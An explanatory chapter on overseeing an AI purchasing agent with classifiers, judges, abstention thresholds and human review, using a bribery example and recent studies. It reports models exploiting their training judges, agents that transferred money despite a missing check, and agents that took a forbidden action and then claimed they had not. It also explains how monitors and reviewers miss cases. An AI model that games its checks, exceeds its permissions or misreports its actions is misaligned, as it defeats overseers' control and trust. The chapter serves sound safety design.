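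In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared this with steering at run time. They took agents trained only for points and mixed each agent's action probabilities with those of a classifier for one kind of harm. The classifiers detected 89.6% of harmful actions on average, close to the 90% in the building firm's example. In the table, an agent that acts at random has 100 violations. The run-time and true-label agents in the last column were steered specifically against deception.

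| Agent | Share of available points | All violations | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 29.7% | 162 | 142 |
| Artificial conscience during training | 27.7% | 106 | 98 |
| Run-time steering, half weight on the classifier | 15.6% | 100 | 79 |
| Run-time steering, full weight on the classifier | 11.9% | 95 | 65 |
| True labels | 13.1% | 82 | 34 |

With full weight on the classifier, the agent ignored the game's rewards and scored no better than a random agent. When points got half the weight, deception rose from 65 to 79. Some of the increase comes from weaker steering, so it doesn't measure the effect of selection alone. The comparison with the artificial conscience is also slightly unfair, because that model targeted many harms at once.

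### Training against a judge

When a model's training reward comes from a judge, each update makes approved answers more likely, including wrong ones. Researchers can measure this in mathematics, where they know which answers are correct.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school maths problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. The judge, which did not change during training, was given the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer. The best judge accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers before training and 47% later. With a weak judge, the share rose from 45% to 99%. The miss rate measured before training was therefore far below the miss rate on the answers that training produced.

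Many of these answers were ordinary mistakes. The best judge accepted one in which every step was right except the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain, so the judge wasn't its only obstacle.

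*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with larger models from Google. As training continued, the judge's rewards rose while its verdicts became less reliable and the model's answers got worse. Accuracy had risen at first, so stopping at the right time would have helped, but nobody could have told when to stop without the correct answers. A firm that trains its agent against a bribery judge would have the same problem.

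A judge that is more accurate on ordinary cases may not be safer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, compared two judges with accuracies of 97.9% and 93.3%. On hard problems, models learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three training runs, but the less accurate judge in only one. Exploitation depended on how often the model produced answers of a kind that the judge wrongly accepted.

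Their experiments also show when the danger is small. No judge failed on easy problems, where models could earn plenty of reward honestly. Training can reinforce a violation that the judge misses only if the agent tries it, and the researchers had first taught the models to give some worthless answers. In three control runs without that preparation, the judge did not fail at any point in the 300 updates.

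### At run time only, or in training too

If the firm uses its classifier only at run time, the risk of signing a corrupt deal depends heavily on what the agent may do after a block. An agent that works down its list until a deal passes will sign a corrupt one 88% of the time. If it may propose only its top-ranked deal and must wait if that is blocked, the figure falls to 10%, even though the top-ranked deal in this example is always corrupt. With two attempts it is 19%. The drawback of limiting attempts is that the firm signs nothing in most months.

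Using the classifier in training lets errors build up from one decision to the next. Suppose one in 1,000 of the agent's proposals is a bribe that the classifier misses, and each update multiplies the odds of a missed bribe by 1.5 because missed bribes earn more reward than honest proposals. After 17 updates, about half the agent's proposals are missed bribes, although the classifier hasn't changed.

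Measuring real violations may not correct this. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a counterexample for Lagrangian training with a learned cost model. A safe action has a reward of 0, an unsafe one has a reward of 1, and the cost budget is zero. The cost model was never trained on the unsafe event, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. Each real violation raises the multiplier, which grows without limit. But the agent's penalty is the multiplier times the predicted cost, so it stays at zero and the agent never changes its behaviour.

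Training against a classifier also makes its later verdicts less informative. In one of Wang's pairings, the judge's acceptance rate on new problems rose from 57% to 91% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A firm whose classifier flagged fewer and fewer payments might mistakenly conclude that its agent had become more honest.

A classifier is still worth using in training. The artificial conscience in the MACHIAVELLI games cut violations by about a third, and the agent lost few points because it could learn other ways to win. Run-time steering, by contrast, had to override an agent that had learned to win by causing harm.

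Training alone isn't enough, however. Saunders and colleagues also tested agents that were penalised heavily for each catastrophe but not blocked, and these agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, even an agent that had mastered the game attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes, apparently because further learning kept overwriting what it had learned from the penalties. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a penalty in the reward left an immorality score of 2.15, compared with 1.90 when they lowered the value of flagged actions directly. With true labels, the scores were 1.26 and 0.13, a much wider gap.

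The firm could use one classifier in training and keep another for run time. This would help to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

### Retraining and second opinions

The obvious remedy is to find the missed cases and retrain the classifier on them. This worked fairly well in Road Runner, though it didn't eliminate deaths. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in their 20,000 training frames, and the retrained classifier cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

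*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer interfaces, describes WebRL, which trains its reward model on the agent's own recent behaviour. According to the survey, keeping judges reliable under sustained optimisation is still an open problem.

Retraining needs examples of attempted catastrophes, and a well-behaved agent produces few. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per frame, and one frame in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe, so collecting 120 examples took about four hours. If only one frame in 100,000 had shown one, collecting them would have taken about 110 days. Corrupt deals are also harder to identify than deaths in Road Runner, which are obvious, because the firm may never find out that a deal was corrupt.

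Another remedy is to run several classifiers and sign a deal only if all of them approve it. If three classifiers each miss 10% of bribes independently, all three miss a given bribe with probability 0.001, and the best approved deal is corrupt only 2% of the time. But if 5% of bribes leave no trace in the record, every classifier misses them, and the best approved deal is corrupt at least 64% of the time, however many classifiers the firm adds.

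Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse judges whose scores are averaged. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the error of the average over J judges has variance

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

When ρ is 0.5, three judges reduce the variance by a third, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. Afrin and Shihab also bound how far the average overrates the best-scoring of K candidates. Apart from a constant, the bound grows with √(log K), so it is about 1.7 times as large for 1,000 candidates as for 10. They prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Unanimous approval of a deal is therefore weak evidence if the classifiers learned from similar data.

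Kenton and colleagues tried a different second opinion, a critic trained to argue against each answer before the judge decided. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training on true answers, and it stayed near that peak. The critic needed a word limit because without one it learned to win almost every argument by writing at length. It is uncertain whether this would work for bribery, because a critic in mathematics can point to a wrong step, but a critic of the soil survey might not know about the brothers' agreement.

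### Limiting the search and auditing the choices

The firm could also make the agent search less. Suppose the agent examines n deals drawn at random and takes the most profitable one that the classifier approves. With 10 deals, the choice is corrupt about 2% of the time, and with 100 about 18%. Choosing the best of n multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most n. A related bound that Wahi cites limits the KL divergence from ordinary sampling to log n − (n − 1)/n. Wahi warns that a small divergence doesn't guarantee safety, because the scorer may be wrong about something the model already does fairly often.

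Alternatively, the agent could pick at random from the 100 most profitable approved deals. About two of these would be corrupt, so the risk would again be 2%, and the firm would usually still get a good deal.

Evidence from programming suggests that less search can be better. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs repeatedly until one passed a limited set of tests, then checked it with a more thorough set. Once they counted the harm from faulty programs that had passed the limited tests, the best number of attempts was often below 10. For weak models it could be zero if a faulty program did more harm than a correct one did good. Weaker models also had a larger share of faulty programs among those that passed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed this on three sets of programming problems.

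Rao and colleagues compared training on the best of 16 attempts with a method that made only two or three and corrected the failures. One model averaged 22.2 across five maths tests with the second method and 20.7 with the first. The corrections relied on known answers, though, so the gain doesn't come only from searching less.

Finally, people can audit a random sample of decisions, though their chance of finding corruption depends heavily on which decisions they sample. If the firm audits 100 random deals from everything the classifier would approve, it has only an 18% chance of finding a corrupt one, even if its auditors never make a mistake. If it audits a single deal that the agent has signed, the chance is 88%. If the agent signs one deal a month and the firm audits each with probability 0.1, the firm has about a 67% chance of uncovering at least one bribe within a year.

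The auditors should also have better information than the classifier. In the hardest group of problems that Rao and colleagues reviewed, human experts found that 49% of the accepted answers were wrong. Reviews by two language models gave figures of 24.4% and 12.6%. An auditor of the firm's deals would need evidence beyond the invoices, for example from visiting the site or asking the permit office how it reached its decision.

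## Abstention and escalation to a person

An audit finds a bribe after the building firm has paid it. To stop doubtful payments beforehand, the firm can give its classifier three possible outputs: allow the payment, block it, or refer it to a person. The third output is an *abstention*, and a classifier that can abstain has a *reject option*.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons to abstain. One is ambiguity, where the record doesn't distinguish the cases, as with the log entries for the soil survey and the permit bribe. The other is novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. If the firm's agent has only ever paid suppliers and then proposes a donation to a castle charity, the classifier has little basis for classifying the donation.

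### Thresholds from costs

The standard rule for when to abstain comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits that paper with the first cost-based model. Under Chow's rule, the classifier estimates the probability of each possibility and gives the answer with the lowest expected cost.

Take the large company that makes 100,000 payments a year, 10 of them bribes. Suppose a missed bribe costs it $1,000,000, a wrongly blocked payment costs $200, and a review costs $50 and always gets the right answer. If a payment is a bribe with probability p, the expected costs are:

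| Answer | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | $1,000,000 × p |
| Block | $200 × (1 − p) |
| Refer | $50 |

Allowing is cheaper than referring when p is below 50/1,000,000, or 0.00005. Blocking is cheaper than referring when 200(1 − p) is below 50, or when p is above 0.75. Between these two values, the classifier should refer the payment. If the company had no reviewer, it would need only one threshold, at about 0.0002.

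The range of bribe probabilities that calls for referral is very wide because a missed bribe costs 20,000 times as much as a review. Even the average payment, with a 0.0001 probability of being a bribe, falls within it. A company with no classifier should therefore review every payment, which would cost $5 million a year, compared with $10 million for allowing them all and $20 million for blocking them all.

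A classifier saves money by moving most payments below the lower threshold. The judge with a recall of 0.74 and a false-alarm rate of 1% passes about 99,000 payments, including 2.6 bribes. On average, each of these payments has a 0.000026 probability of being a bribe, so the company can allow them. It should refer the roughly 1,007 payments that the judge flags, of which 0.7% are bribes. The reviews then cost about $50,000 a year and the missed bribes $2.6 million.

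The number of referrals can change abruptly. If the judge missed slightly more than half of the bribes, the payments it passed would have an average probability of being bribes above 0.00005, and the company should review all 100,000 payments.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that Chow's rule doesn't need exact probabilities, only which side of each threshold a case falls on. The rule blocks a payment whether its probability of being a bribe is 0.8 or 0.96. But an estimate on the wrong side of a threshold leads to the wrong answer, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

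### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Suppose the reviewer approves a share e of the bribes that reach her but never rejects an honest payment. Referring a payment now costs 50 + 1,000,000ep on average. The classifier should allow a payment when p is below 0.00005/(1 − e) and block it when p is above 150/(200 + 1,000,000e).

| Bribes the reviewer misses | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
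| None | 0.00005 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.00005 | 0.015 |
| 10% | 0.00006 | 0.0015 |
| 50% | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 75% or more | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The upper threshold falls quickly as the reviewer misses more bribes. If she misses 10% of them, reviewing the 1,007 flagged payments costs about $790,000, mostly from the bribes she approves. Blocking all 1,007 costs $200,000. Review is cheaper for this group only if she misses fewer than about 2% of bribes. If she misses 75% or more, the company should not send her any payments to review.

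The company can reverse a blocked payment after reviewing a complaint. An honest supplier who doesn't get paid will complain and send evidence, while people who take bribes have less reason to draw attention to themselves.

A reviewer may also judge some kinds of case better than others. An engineer can recognise an overpriced soil survey but may know nothing about officials' relatives. *Learning to defer* accounts for this by training the classifier on the reviewer's past decisions as well as on the correct answers. Suppose the classifier is wrong about 20% of both doubtful surveys and doubtful family ties, while the engineer is wrong about 5% of the surveys and 40% of the family ties. Chow's rule with a single figure for the reviewer would treat the two groups alike, whereas a classifier that has learned to defer would refer only the surveys. The method aims to minimise the combined loss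 on cases like those in training. It assumes that the reviewer still decides as she did in the training data, so the company would need new data if it hired someone else or if she grew careless.

### Guarantees for a classifier that abstains

Another approach starts from a target error rate instead of costs. *Selective classification* describes an abstaining classifier by its *coverage*, the share of cases it decides, and its *risk*, the error rate among those cases. If the classifier abstains more often, coverage falls, and risk usually falls with it.

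*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies this to language-model judges that mark answers to factual questions. The method runs the judge on calibration questions with known answers and records how uncertain it is about each verdict. It then looks for the loosest uncertainty threshold at which a statistical upper bound on the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below the target. For a fixed threshold that passes this test, the true error rate among accepted verdicts is within the target with 95% confidence. The proof assumes that the calibration questions and later questions are independent draws from the same source.

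The judges decided few cases when the target was strict. With a target of 20%, the largest judge decided all the cases in one set of trivia questions. It decided 78% of them with a target of 10% and 21% with a target of 5%. On a harder set, it decided only 2% with a target of 5%. These were small models, and a stronger judge would presumably decide more.

For rare offences, the company needs to limit the miss rate rather than the error rate. A judge that labelled all the company's payments honest would have an error rate of 0.01% at full coverage but would miss every bribe. The company can use *conformal calibration* to set a limit on the miss rate.

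A company with 99 confirmed bribes from the past could run its classifier on all of them and take the fifth-lowest suspicion score as its cutoff. It would then allow only payments that score below the cutoff and refer the rest to a person. If the next bribe is like the earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls below the cutoff is at most 5 in 100. This holds however bad the classifier is, though a bad one will refer many honest payments. To get the chance down to 1 in 1,000, the company would need 999 confirmed bribes.

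This guarantee depends on past and future bribes being interchangeable. The company's confirmed bribes are those that somebody discovered, and an agent that searches for deals the classifier approves will find different bribes. Consultants can also change how they write invoices.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) is an early example of using the method with language models. It presents KnowNo, in which a language model scores several possible next steps for a robot. Conformal calibration sets a cutoff, and the robot asks a person for help unless exactly one step scores above it. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, the robot asks which one. Unlike the person asked about the bowl, a reviewer of the firm's payments may not know the answer.

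### Can a model's stated confidence set the thresholds?

The easiest way to get the probability that a payment is a bribe is to ask the judge. Its probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often the payments are bribes. For example, 30% of the payments it scores at 30% should be bribes.

A judge that answers in whole numbers from 0 to 100 can't express the company's lower threshold, because its smallest answer above zero is 200 times that threshold. Models also use few of the available numbers. Dai and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond 0–100* that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions, and was right on 79% of those.

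The same model did well on other questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored the squared gap between stated confidence and the result, so lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and says "25%" each time would score 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, while five models scored worse than the guesser. A firm therefore can't assume that a model that is well calibrated on one task will also be well calibrated on payments.

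More capable models can still be badly overconfident on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only 10%. Picking problems with high estimates tends to select overestimates, which probably explains part of the gap. The estimates were still somewhat informative, since the model tended to give higher ones to the problems it went on to solve.

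The most favourable evidence comes from *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, in which Hsiao (2026) told LLM judges that they had been overconfident and asked them to argue both sides before answering. On tests of whether a text was faithful to its source, this cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's average calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. An error that size may be acceptable for the company's upper threshold of 0.75, but it is far too large for a threshold of 0.00005.

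Part of the problem may be that the confidence a model states doesn't reflect the information it has about its own accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal activations, but it was almost unrelated to their stated confidence. A firm that runs its own model could read this internal signal, though someone would still have to test it on real bribery cases.

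Treating a judge's confidence figures as calibrated when they aren't can defeat the purpose of a threshold. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), thresholds set this way for GPT-4 were supposed to produce 85% agreement with people, but never did on two of the four datasets.

It is safer to use the judge's figure only to sort payments into groups, and then count the bribes in each group. This is slow for rare offences. To show with 95% confidence that a group's rate is below 0.00005, the company would have to investigate about 60,000 payments from that group and find no bribes.

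### Letting the agent decide when to stop

The firm could instead tell the agent the penalty for a mistake and let it decide when to ask. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with exam questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining to answer earned nothing. Answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the probability of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), so with a penalty of 100 a model should answer only when it is about 99% sure. The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty.

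When the researchers applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence, every model lost fewer points on the hardest questions, even though the confidence figures were poor. The company's costs correspond to a penalty of about 20,000, since allowing an honest payment saves a $50 review and allowing a bribe loses almost $1,000,000. A separate program should do this arithmetic.

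Agents with tools have similar trouble. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, built 263 pairs of office tasks. In each pair, the agent should finish one task and should refuse or ask a question in the other, because of a single change such as a missing detail or two files that contradict each other. The best of 17 models got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs. Models have improved since, but the failures are worth knowing about:

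- On average, agents completed 81% of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59% of those they shouldn't.
- They were no more cautious when a task would change something than when it only asked for a report.
- When the reason to stop appeared during the task, 74% of the agents that failed had already seen it in a tool's output.
- In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, agents took the forbidden action and then told the user that they hadn't.

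Two models noted that a required check was missing and transferred $500 anyway. One of them and two other models tried to send $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. A gate that held large transfers until someone approved them would have stopped the $5,000,000 attempts without relying on the agent's judgment.

### Missing facts and disagreements

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the classifier lacks a fact or that informed people would split evenly. Referring the decision to a person has a different effect in each situation.

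If the firm doesn't know whether the consultant delivered a survey, a reviewer can ask for the report or visit the site. Software can do some of this checking. The judges tested by Badshah and colleagues searched the web when they were unsure, then tried again. With a 20% error target, this raised one judge's coverage on a set of hard questions from 7% to 82%. But in 14% to 29% of cases, the search results left the judge less certain. The firm's software could likewise check company registers and past prices first, and refer only the payments still in doubt to a reviewer.

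A reviewer who reads the same record as the classifier and cannot investigate further will do little better than the classifier. If nobody can find out what the brothers said over dinner, referring the case to a person mainly changes who is responsible for the guess.

Suppose instead that everyone knows the facts about the $5,000 thank-you: the official passed the site on the merits, nobody mentioned money beforehand, and the firm wants to reward her. Reviewers may still disagree about whether this is a bribe. Another phone call won't settle it, so the answer will depend on which reviewer is on duty. The cost calculation assumes a perfect review, which isn't available in this case.

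Referral can still get a decision from someone with the authority to make it. The manager, with a lawyer's advice, could decide that the firm never rewards officials and write that down, so that the next thank-you needs no referral. It makes sense to send such cases to whoever sets the firm's policy, and factual questions to whoever can investigate. If the firm sends both to the same clerk, it will get unexplained and possibly inconsistent rulings.

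To tell the two kinds of doubt apart, the firm could give several reviewers a sample of referred cases with all the facts anyone can find. If the reviewers agree, the classifier was missing facts, but if they still disagree, the firm needs a rule.

### Confident errors

Referral works only for payments that the classifier scores as uncertain. About 98% of the company's $2.65 million in yearly costs comes from the 2.6 bribes that the judge passes, which no reviewer sees. A bribe disguised as a well-documented survey may get a lower score than an honest but badly written invoice.

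The company can lower the threshold for referral, but that helps only if missed bribes score higher than honest payments. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a panel of language-model judges that could support a claim, refute it, or give a verdict that took neither side. In 28 cases the panel took a side when it shouldn't have, with an average confidence of 0.90. When it was right to take a side, its average confidence was 0.93. A cutoff of 0.90 still let through 16 of the 28 mistakes, and no cutoff tested removed them without also removing many correct verdicts. Confidence here reflected how strongly the panel favoured one side, not whether the evidence was mixed.

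A separate check for novelty can catch some errors that a classifier makes with high confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a filter that compares each case with the training data before it reaches the classifier. The filter would refer the first castle donation to a person, even if the classifier would have rated a charitable donation harmless with high confidence. It would miss a bribe that resembles the honest invoices in the training data.

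Random referral also reaches those, but rarely. If the company reviewed 1% of the payments its judge passed, it would spend about $50,000 a year and have roughly a 3% chance of finding a bribe. Most years it would find nothing, so it would learn little about the judge's miss rate.

### Reviewers who approve nearly everything

The best recent evidence on human approval comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that many stopped paying close attention. By August 2026 the acceptance rate was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

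A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

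Anthropic was arguing for its own classifier, and the testers weren't working on code they cared about. An accountant personally liable for a payment would probably check more carefully. But given the company's costs, review is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than 25% of bribes, so a catch rate of 13.6% would be too low.

The classifier can't fully replace human review either. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

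Payment reviewers also face long runs of honest cases. By commonly quoted industry estimates, 90% or more of anti-money-laundering alerts turn out to be false. For the company's judge, the share would be over 99%.

Referring more payments to a reviewer can stop fewer bribes, because she gives each one less attention as the volume grows. Suppose she catches 90% of the bribes when she gets 200 referrals a year, 6 of them bribes, but only 60% when she gets 1,000, 7.4 of them bribes. She stops 5.4 bribes in the first case and 4.4 in the second. The company can measure her catch rate by planting invented bribes among the referrals, much as Anthropic's experiment did with commands, and refer fewer payments if the rate falls.

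Reviewers also need enough context to judge a request. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent put to them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of that gap may arise because plans give people more to disagree about, but a whole plan also shows what each step is for. A request that reads "Pay $5,000, consultancy, site works" gives a reviewer almost no evidence of whether the payment is a bribe. She needs to see the permit application, the date of the officer's decision, any known link between the consultant and the officer, what other surveyors charge, and whether a survey report exists. The software should mark any missing evidence and show why it referred the payment.

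Anthropic removes the agent's prose from its classifier's input so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. A human reviewer could reduce the same risk by looking at the evidence before reading the agent's explanation.

Kaptein and colleagues add that a policy should specify what an approval permits. If the reviewer approves a survey contract, the agent shouldn't treat this as approval for a "success fee" in an appendix. They also warn that someone can lead an agent to the approval stage through steps that each look harmless, which is another reason to show the reviewer the whole deal.

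### What the agent does while it waits

For most purchases, the agent can hold the payment, tell the manager and get on with other work. But it should finish its checks and get the manager's answer before the first step it can't undo. In the budget example, the consultant could collect by direct debit as soon as the agent had signed, so a review that began after the signature might come too late. In tests by Liu and colleagues, several agents cancelled a flight and only then noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

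The agent also needs a safe reply to give when it escalates to a person. If a permit officer hints at a payment and the agent replies "my manager is considering your proposal", the officer may take that as interest in a bribe. A fixed message that the firm will pay only the official fee avoids this.

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user, and if no user is available, the program ends. A purchasing agent blocked for a suspected bribe may try another bribe, and repeated attempts make it more likely that one gets through. It should therefore stop pursuing the permit after one such block until a person has reviewed the case.

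Waiting can also do harm. Holding back wages or an agreed payment may breach a contract, and a supplier close to bankruptcy may not survive the delay. These costs should be added to the $50 for a review. If a one-day delay costs the supplier and the firm a total of $950, referring the payment costs $1,000, and the lower threshold rises from 0.00005 to 0.001.

The consultant's threat is harder to handle because shields and referral both rely on a safe action being available in the meantime. Suppose he demands $5,000 by five o'clock or he will wreck an $80,000 crane, and there is a 10% chance he means it. Missing the deadline then costs the firm $8,000 on average, 160 times the price of a review. If a reviewer answers in time nine times out of ten, and can prevent the damage when she does, the average falls to $800. For such cases, the firm needs a reviewer it can reach in time more than it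 needs a better threshold.

The agent can also do things that don't depend on the answer, such as calling the police, having the crane moved and warning its driver. The firm has to decide beforehand what the agent should do if nobody answers. For ordinary payments, the agent should not pay without an answer. Otherwise, people will learn to send doubtful invoices on a Friday evening, when a reply is less likely. If the threat is to the driver and not the crane, the firm may prefer to let the agent pay without waiting and report the payment to the manager the same day.
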